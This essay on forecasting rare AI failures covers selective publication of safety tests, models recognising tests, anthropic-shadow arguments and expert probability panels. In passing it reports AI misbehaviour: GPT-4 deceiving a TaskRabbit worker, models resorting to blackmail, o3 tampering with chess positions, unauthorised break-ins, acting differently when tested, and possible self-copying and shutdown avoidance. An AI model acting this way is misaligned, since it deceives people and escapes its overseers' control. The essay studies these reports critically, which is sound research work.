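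To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is within the margin of error of about 20 points each way, so it could be luck, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

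Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which made these models and competes on the leaderboard. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the simulated gain from private testing, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. But the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on the simulation. It shows how selective publication can raise a model's score, though not that any company has published its safety test results selectively.

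Research on scheming may have the opposite bias. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at AISI argue that this research relies too much on striking anecdotes. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her trainers had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

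In a well-known anecdote from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model posed as a blind person so that a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. OpenAI has not published the full exchange, so outsiders can't check what other hints the model received.

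Even a carefully counted rate can mislead if researchers chose the scenario because it produced bad behaviour. In an Anthropic experiment, models blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair, but the scenario put strong pressure on them and ruled out other ways of reaching their goal. Suppose a team tries 50 scenarios, and a model resorts to blackmail in 80% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 49. The 80% may be reproducible, but the average over all 50 scenarios is 1.6%. Unless those scenarios resemble ordinary use, neither figure is a forecast of how often the model will blackmail anyone.

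Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that anecdotes are good enough when the concern is the worst case. They answer that a single case could be an accident of the circumstances, just as a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may have made an honest mistake. They are right that one case can't establish how often a failure happens, but a genuine case shows that the failure is possible, which can be a good reason to test for it.

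Another objection is that AI improves too quickly for slow, careful studies. They accept that researchers should sometimes publish early, but think the field favours speed too much. A third objection is that the stakes are high enough to justify acting on weak evidence. They reply that the importance of a risk shouldn't change how we assess the evidence for it. A government can follow this advice and still be cautious, since even a 1% chance of disaster may justify expensive precautions.

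The critics don't fault all the research equally. They praise some studies for using control conditions, and they accept that OpenAI's o3 cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games. They don't estimate how far selection has inflated published rates. AISI met one of their main demands in its July 2026 hacking test by reporting the total number of runs as well as the number that went wrong.

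### What developers leave out

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card or model card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities and the tests run on it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found technical categories of information in over 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

There is even less information about agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 56% of safety-related entries (135 of 240). Across all topics, the share was 15% (198 of 1,350), according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The other developers may have tested the underlying language model, but an agent's behaviour also depends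 on its tools, memory and permissions. This is a serious gap for the invented question, which is about agents.

A detailed system card can still be hard to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some of the main results depended on internal test methods or on set-ups that outsiders can't access. It also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google on some points, such as whether a model had seen test questions during training.

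These reviews show that safety information is missing, but not why. A developer may have withheld a result it disliked, left out a result it thought too dull to publish, or never run the test. Only the first is certain to make the published record look too safe. Measuring the bias in failure rates requires comparing published and unpublished results from the same kind of test. None of these sources makes that comparison, and neither do Singh and colleagues or Summerfield and colleagues. Forecasters therefore have good reason to suspect that published failure rates are biased, but no established figure for correcting them.

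### Models that recognise tests

Published rates could be misleading even if developers released every result, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed each of 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked questions designed to reveal whether it could tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

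These figures are for models that had been asked to look for tests. A model in the middle of a task may never check whether it is being tested. Summerfield and colleagues made this objection to earlier work of the same kind. They compared that work's reasoning to claiming that a program knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes.

Researchers can also check whether models say, unprompted, that they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming, and the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These are minimum figures for how often the models recognised a test, because a model may recognise one without saying so.

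A model that recognises a test can raise or lower the measured failure rate. It may behave well because it expects someone to check its work, or badly because it thinks it is in a simulation where nobody can be hurt. Mistaking reality for a simulation may have contributed to the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. A model that believed this could have mistaken a real company's server for part of the exercise.

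Suppose a model recognises 60% of tests and mistakes 10% of real sessions for tests. The table gives results for two such models, with invented failure rates.

| | Fails when it thinks it is in a test | Fails otherwise | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that behaves better in tests | 0.5% | 5% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Model that behaves worse in tests | 5% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 1.0% |

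The first model fails about twice as often in real use as in tests, while the second fails less than a third as often in real use as in tests. Running more trials would measure the failure rate in tests more precisely, but it would not show how often either model fails in real use.

The rates in testing and real use would match if the model suspected a test equally often in both and its suspicion had the same effect. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore separates two sources of suspicion. The first is the task itself, such as a request to handle a dangerous secret. The same task would also seem suspicious in real use, so a test of it could still be representative, provided that people give the model such tasks. The second is an artificial setting, such as a company with no history and only three emails. If the setting makes the model suspect a test, the result is less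 likely to carry over to real use.

Some developers have begun to compare safety tests with real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures how often a model called Beam mentions being in a test in each setting. The rates were similar, except in an evaluation of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. That is reassuring, but the report acknowledges that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also warns that counts of such remarks may be unreliable. It cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of tests affected its behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. A forecaster therefore can't apply one standard correction to every published test.

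### Ways to reduce the bias

Researchers can preregister a test by publishing the plan before they see any results. The plan states which system they will test, how many trials they will run and what will count as a failure. This makes it harder to change the definition of failure afterwards or stop as soon as the result looks good.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how to preregister a study when new models appear every few months. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a striking result. The researchers tested 14 existing models, then registered their plan on 25 March 2026, along with rules for which future models would qualify. Grok 4.20, the first model to qualify, was the main test, and five later models were follow-ups. The researchers could not have adjusted their plan to suit these models' results, because the models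 had not yet been released.

Planning a test doesn't force anyone to publish the result. In medicine, public registries of clinical trials let outsiders see that a trial took place even if its results never appear. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) notes that scientists created these registries partly to deal with publication bias. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) mentions PREP-Eval, a preregistration system for AI tests, but describes it as not yet implemented.

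Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including scores for private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once. A similar rule for safety tests would stop a developer from publishing only the best of five runs.

When full publication is impossible, publishing the number of attempts still helps a great deal. In the example of 1,000 teams, the 79 that saw three or more failures would report about 261 failures between them. If readers also learn that another 921 teams ran the test and saw no more than two failures each, they can work out that the overall failure rate is between 0.26% (if those teams saw none) and 2.1% (if they all saw two). They can get a better estimate by finding the failure rate at which about 8% of teams would see three or more failures in 100 trials, which is 1%, the true rate.

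*STREAM* is a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological risk. Its checklist includes the number of test runs, the uncertainty in the results and the safeguards that were active, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). A complete report makes flaws in the tests easier to find, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed.

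Independent evaluators can reduce a developer's control over what becomes public if they can publish without its approval. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses assessments by outsiders who work inside an AI company. In one arrangement, the company has a limited time to correct factual errors and request the removal of sensitive details, while the evaluators keep editorial control. Companies might be more willing to host evaluators who publish nothing, but forecasters would learn nothing from their assessments.

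Evaluators can be biased too. A research group that attracts funding and press coverage by finding alarming behaviour has a reason to publish its most alarming tests, so it should preregister its tests and report its attempts, just as a developer should.

### When nobody survives to keep the record

Disasters that kill everyone are an extreme case of selection, because no one would be left to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the historical record look too safe. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions observers need to exist, not to the AI company.) The paper mainly covers natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

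The simplest example in "Anthropic Shadow" assumes a 50% chance of a huge eruption in a given period and a 10% chance that humanity survives it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, about 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on only about 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with people, and only 50 of these, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

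In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance that observers survive it, the true chance exceeds the rate that survivors find by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had similarly argued that Earth's long survival doesn't show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers can only exist on a planet that has escaped them.

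Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 describes how few eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know the true rate. But survivors know how many eruptions they found and want to estimate the rate. Their survival is itself evidence of a low rate, since inhabitants seldom last long on planets with frequent deadly eruptions.

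A larger invented example has a million planets where the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period, and a million where it is 1 in 11. The inhabitants again have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. We live on one of these planets and find one eruption in the past 11 periods.

| After 11 periods | Chance of 1 in 2 | Chance of 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
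| Planets that still have people | 1,400 | 391,000 |
| Planets with people and exactly one past eruption | 540 | 38,600 |

Among planets that still have people, 39% of the dangerous kind have a record of one eruption, compared with 10% of the safer kind. But so few dangerous planets still have people that, among planets with a record like ours, the safer kind outnumber the dangerous kind by about 70 to 1. The observed frequency of 1 in 11 is therefore a good guide. Concluding from the two percentages alone that our planet is probably dangerous would be a mistake, which Thomas describes as neglecting the base rate.

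Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, who studies Earth's history but would exist whether or not life on Earth survived. She could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out the Earthlings, so the anthropic shadow can't affect her. If she and an Earthling called Jack know the same facts about eruptions, Thomas sees no reason why they should estimate different rates. Jack also knows that he is Jack, but that isn't evidence about volcanoes.

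Thomas acknowledges that part of his argument is controversial. Philosophers disagree about what a person should infer from existing, or from being one observer among many, and some answers would change how Jill should reason. But the original argument still needs a reason why the survival of the living isn't evidence that the danger is low, and the observation that dead people keep no records doesn't provide one.

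This dispute hardly affects forecasts of failures that humanity survives. If an AI agent caused $100 million in damage or ten deaths, nearly everyone would still be alive. Q would effectively be 1, and the formula of Ćirković and colleagues would give a factor of 1, which means no correction. The same is true of a disaster that killed a million people. The anthropic shadow could matter for estimates of human extinction from AI, but even if Thomas is right that survival counts as evidence, the record is only a few years long and can rule out only very high rates of extinction.

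## Asking experts and forecasters for small probabilities

Incident lists and published tests rarely settle how likely a serious AI failure is, so forecasters also ask people for their personal probabilities. The intelligence tournaments of 2011 to 2015 showed that people can estimate probabilities well for political questions a few months ahead. Estimating is much harder when the right answer might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs several large surveys on AI risk. He told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

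### Where small numbers go wrong

Many people answer in whole percentages. Someone who thinks a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance must choose between 0%, which means impossible, and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. If half of a panel of such people wrote 0% and half wrote 1%, the average would be 0.5%, fifty times what any of them believed. People also write 1% to mean "hardly ever", without considering whether 0.1% would be closer. For a disaster that would kill millions, writing 1% instead of 0.1% makes the estimate of expected deaths ten times higher.

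Careless answers push small estimates upwards, because nobody can answer below zero. Suppose 95 people answer 0.1%, and another five misread the question and answer 50%. The average is 2.6%, though the median (the middle answer) is still 0.1%.

Experienced forecasters' estimates can vary widely too. In 2024 Samotsvety asked its members how likely AI was to kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years, and one member admitted wavering between 0.2% and 20%. Three members also estimated the chance that an alien invasion would kill that many. The highest estimate was 0.1%, which was 400,000 times the lowest.

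The wording of a question can change even a careful answer. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. If asked how confident they are that a star *will* come up, a person could reasonably say 1/6, since only one star is certain. If asked whether a star *could* come up, they might say 4/6. CSET thinks most uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance of this kind, and suggests using measures called belief and plausibility, which for the die would be 1/6 and 4/6. Reporting both numbers is more honest when they are far apart, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention still has to choose a figure between them.

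### Percentages and odds

The clearest evidence that format matters comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in forecasting threats to humanity. Asking for the chance of extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the public's estimates by a factor of a million, enough to turn 1% into 1 in 100 million. Readers discussed this result under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

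A commenter noted that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds like a low estimate and a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds like a high one, though they are the same. One explanation is that people usually see percentages used for events such as elections, where the probability is between about 5% and 95%, and odds used for events such as lotteries.

The odds format may not be the only reason for the lower answers. Judging from the discussion, people who answered in odds also saw examples of very unlikely events, which could have pulled their answers down. Another commenter proposed testing two groups to separate these causes. One would answer in percentages after seeing rare examples, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and the other in odds after seeing common ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the group using odds still gave far lower answers, the format would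 be responsible.

An employee of the institute, giving a personal view, thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions) are more comfortable with probabilities. A commenter replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand instead of a million, their 1% estimate for human extinction by 2100 would become 1 in 100,000.

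Asking for percentages may distort trained forecasters' estimates somewhat, but probably less than it distorts the public's. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, so the percentage format evidently did not keep them above 1%. They might still have given lower estimates if asked for odds. Measuring the difference would require randomly assigning trained forecasters to one format or the other.

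### Comparisons and "1 in X" scales

An interviewer can help someone give a small probability by comparing the event with others whose frequency is known. Runs of heads from a fair coin are convenient because their chances are easy to calculate.

| Heads in a row | Chance | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 1 in 8,192 | 0.01% |
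| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |

Suppose the invented question had a threshold of $100 billion instead of $100 million, and a forecaster answered 1%. The interviewer asks whether she would rather win a prize if the failure happens or if a coin lands heads seven times in a row. If she chooses the coin, her probability is below 0.8%. The interviewer then offers ten heads in a row. If she now chooses the failure, her probability is between 0.1% and 0.8%, and she said 1% only to mean "unlikely".

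The comparison makes her answer consistent with her other beliefs, but not necessarily accurate. The public survey also suggests that examples may pull answers towards their own probabilities. An interviewer can check for this by starting some people with common events and others with very rare ones. If the two groups give very different answers, the examples are shaping them.

Known frequencies help more when the forecaster builds her estimate from them. Samotsvety did this for volcanoes. Its first estimate was that between three and ten eruptions in the past 2,000 years would each kill a million people if they happened today, which gives a chance of 1.5% to 5% per decade. It then multiplied the frequency of large eruptions by the chance that one would strike near a big city before people could leave, and added the chance of wider disruption. This gave 0.09% to 0.48%, less than a tenth of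 the first estimate. Samotsvety settled on 0.2% to 2%. Working through the steps can move a first estimate a long way, though no one can yet say which figure was closest. AI agents have no long record like that of eruptions, so more of the steps would be guesses.

A "1 in X" scale deals with rounding, because 1 in 10,000 is as easy to write as 1 in 100. Such scales usually give each tenfold change the same space, so the midpoint between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. On an ordinary percentage scale, the midpoint would be about 0.5%. A person who marks the middle when unsure would therefore give an answer about five times higher on the percentage scale.

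The public survey shows that people will give very small probabilities when they answer in odds, but not that these are more accurate. Nobody can check a probability of extinction against outcomes. A cautious interviewer would ask each person in both formats, a few days apart, and have them explain any large difference.

### Written estimates before discussion

When a group discusses a question before anyone has written an answer, the first or most senior speaker can influence everyone else. The Delphi method prevents this by having people answer separately and anonymously. They then read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the method reduces conformity and deference to status, and lets people revise answers that came from misreading a definition.

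Neither their study nor the tournament compared this procedure with open discussion, so neither shows that it improves probabilities below 1%. The procedure does preserve a record of disagreement. Suppose five engineers would privately put the probability of a failure at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%. If the head of the laboratory speaks first and says 2%, the others may write numbers between 1% and 3%. A reader would think five people had independently agreed, when their real views differed by a factor of a thousand.

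### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions, which ask for quantities that the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.

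These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth will fall in them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke measures how far her results depart from those shares with

I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in each range and pᵢ is the share that should have. With N questions, her calibration score is roughly the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom (a standard statistical yardstick) is at least 2NI. In plain terms, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by luck.

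The table scores two invented experts on ten questions.

| | Below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B was overconfident, since six of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have contained nine. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't get a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the narrowness score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. To match Expert A's weight, Expert B would need a narrowness score more than 400 times Expert A's.

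This test protects well against experts who are overconfident about quantities of ordinary size, but it can't check probabilities far below 1%, because it looks at events that should happen 5% of the time. If an expert gave 300 events a 0.1% chance each and none of them happened, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their true rate at 1%, ten times what she claimed.

Cooke's method could still help with the invented question if experts estimated the separate quantities that determine its answer. An organiser could write test questions about how many agent sessions trigger an alert, or what share of unauthorised actions a monitor misses. The experts who did well would then estimate similar quantities that nobody has measured, and the forecaster would multiply them to get the small probability. The main panels on AI risk have not weighted experts by their performance on test questions.

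### The 2022 tournament and its sequel

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote a summary with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, in four stages. The organisers paid participants for accuracy, for persuading others, and for predicting what other participants would say.

"Forecasting Existential Risks" reports forecasts of human extinction and of catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

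The figures for AI alone are easy to confuse with these totals. In his interview, Karger recalled 6% and 1% as the estimates for AI, but those are the totals for all causes, so he probably misremembered. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI, which must be the experts' figure, since the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute, in April and May 2023, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned group had eleven experts. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

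The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's moved from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project.

### LEAP's conditional forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a larger group through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026. The survey again defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of people dying within five years, this time directly because of AI. Experts gave separate probabilities for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

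| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the two later dates, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

LEAP participants also estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. In 2022, superforecasters had given lower probabilities of extinction from AI than experts had, but here they gave a slightly higher probability of serious harm. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how bad the worst outcomes could be.

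The death and damage criteria in that threshold are far from equivalent. At the $10 million per death that some prediction markets use, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million, or 1/200 of $100 billion. Most events that meet the threshold will probably do so through deaths.

Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by each group's probability of the event gives about 15.5% for the experts and 17.5% for the superforecasters. These figures are approximate, because the product of two medians isn't always the median of the products. They are the closest any of the panels comes to the invented question, but a forecaster shouldn't simply copy them. The invented question has a lower threshold, which makes a "yes" more likely. It also requires an agent to exceed its authorisation, while LEAP's respondents were thinking of infrastructure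 errors, cyberattacks and military systems, and many such events would involve no such breach.

A median also hides a lot of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement among the experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### A 23% that was not a probability

Experts on the LEAP panel estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose rapid progress as the best description of what had happened in AI. When LEAP began, the institute reported the average expert's answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. Critics pointed out the difference in November 2025, and the institute corrected its wording.

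Two hypothetical respondents show why the distinction matters. One is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The other thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, but the first thinks a majority for "rapid" is impossible, while the second gives it a 23% chance.

An estimate of overall risk needs the probability of rapid progress, and the published vote share isn't that probability. Multiplying the 10% chance of catastrophe under rapid progress by 23%, then adding the risk from the other scenarios, would carry the mistake into the total. If the risk under moderate progress lies between the other two, a reader can conclude only that the overall figure for 2100 is roughly between 2% and 10%.

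### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

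If companies and governments carried on as before, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. AI misalignment was at about 17%. If they made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, these three averages fell to about 12%, 12% and 9%, but all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

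Several features of the design could have produced high numbers. Someone with no idea how bad a risk is might give 20 points to each of the five levels, and the highest averages are close to 20%, though this doesn't prove that anyone answered that way. An expert who believed in a 1 in 1,000 chance would have had to assign a tenth of a point, and the format does little to encourage such small answers. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few high answers can raise. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the mean is 10.8%.

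The dollar threshold may be easier to reach than it seems. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, according to the institute's 2026 survey report. At that rate, losses over five years would total about $105 billion. AI was responsible for only part of this, but an expert who added up losses over the whole period could forecast a "catastrophe" without imagining any single disaster.

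The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports its results as at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance that at least one turns catastrophic would be much higher. Eighteen independent risks at exactly 10% each would give a combined chance of 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If a single event triggered all the risks, the combined chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, about 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

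### Which estimates can be compared

Samotsvety, a small group with forecasting experience, made its estimate in 2024, before these panels. Six members gave figures for AI, from 1% to 40%, which the group combined into about 10%. An AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war, so adding Samotsvety's figures for different causes would count some outcomes more than once.

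| Panel | Event | By | Condition | Respondents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | At least 10% of people die within five years, any cause | 2100 | None | Experts; superforecasters | 20%; 9% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | None | Experts; superforecasters | 6%; 1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | Experts; superforecasters | About 3%; 0.38% |
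| Sequel, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse caused by AI | 2100 | None | 11 concerned; 11 sceptics | 20%; 0.12% |
| LEAP, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2100 | Slow progress; rapid progress | Experts | 2%; 10% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | Experts; superforecasters; public | 62%; 70%; 35% |
| Delphi study, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | No extra safeguards | 34 to 163 experts per risk | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
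| Samotsvety, 2024 | AI causes more than a million deaths in one year | 2034 | None | 6 forecasters | About 10% |

Figures within a row can be compared because everyone answered about the same event. The tournament's experts gave AI extinction about eight times the probability that superforecasters did. The 2023 sequel's ratio of more than 160 comes from people the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it doesn't measure how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general.

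Comparisons between rows need more care because the thresholds differ. LEAP and the Delphi study both give 10%, but LEAP's figure is for a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people, while the Delphi threshold is a million. Saeri and colleagues put the tournaments' estimates for the larger kind of catastrophe at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

The Delphi and LEAP estimates are in tension. Any AI event that meets the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses also meets LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, so it should be less likely. Yet the Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by September 2030, while the LEAP experts' forecasts implied about a 15.5% chance of the much milder event by 2031. The Delphi study's inclusion of "similar harm" and accumulated losses may explain some of the gap, and differences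 in participants and format may explain the rest. Citing only one of these panels would mislead readers about what experts think.

### Who joins a panel

People who worry about AI are more likely to spend hours answering questions about it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 experts put some risk at 20% and the other 900 put it at 1%. The average estimate is 2.9%. If 60% of the worried experts reply but only 10% of the others do, the average among those who reply is 8.6%. The median is 1% in both cases, but it would jump to 20% if worried experts made up more than half of the replies.

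The Delphi study was vulnerable to this problem. Its organisers invited 826 people directly or through other experts, and 163 completed the survey. The other 109 respondents presumably came through professional networks or a public form on which people nominated themselves. Experts rated only risks in their own field, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be more concerned about those risks.

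About 42% of the experts in the tournament, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on threats to humanity. A commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, though nobody tested this. In the 2023 project, staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the movement recommended the concerned experts.

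Superforecasters are chosen for their record, but they earned it on questions that resolved within about two years, and many know less than specialists about how AI systems fail. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack, and accepted that the specialists' probabilities might be less well calibrated.

### Why debate barely narrowed the gap

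Few people changed their minds during the tournament, although the organisers paid them to persuade one another. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original reasoning was no longer fresh in memory. The same participant never got to know their team of about a dozen people, most of them behind anonymous usernames. Another participant regretted the lack of live conversation.

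The 2023 project fixed much of this by using smaller groups and video calls and running for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the gap between them was still about 20 percentage points, so poor communication can't be the main explanation.

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was expected to narrow a typical pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. The question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Karger says the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. If it didn't, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%,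 so they expected to learn very little.

Even that finding would leave the groups far apart. Raising someone's probability of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 20% takes evidence about 250 times more likely if AI causes a catastrophe than if it doesn't. By the sceptics' own account, the ratio for the METR finding would be only about ten.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass human thinking in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that one of a wider set of terrible outcomes would happen within the next thousand years. This set included extinction and a large fall in population or well-being. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

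Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, though probably not all of it. A steady risk that totals 30% over a thousand years would give about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The sceptics must think that the risk is low this century and rises later, or that most of the terrible outcomes would fall short of extinction or lasting collapse.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation for the tournament results. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely when they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, the researchers found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried others were. This evidence fits the explanation, but it would also fit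 a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only after several more advances.

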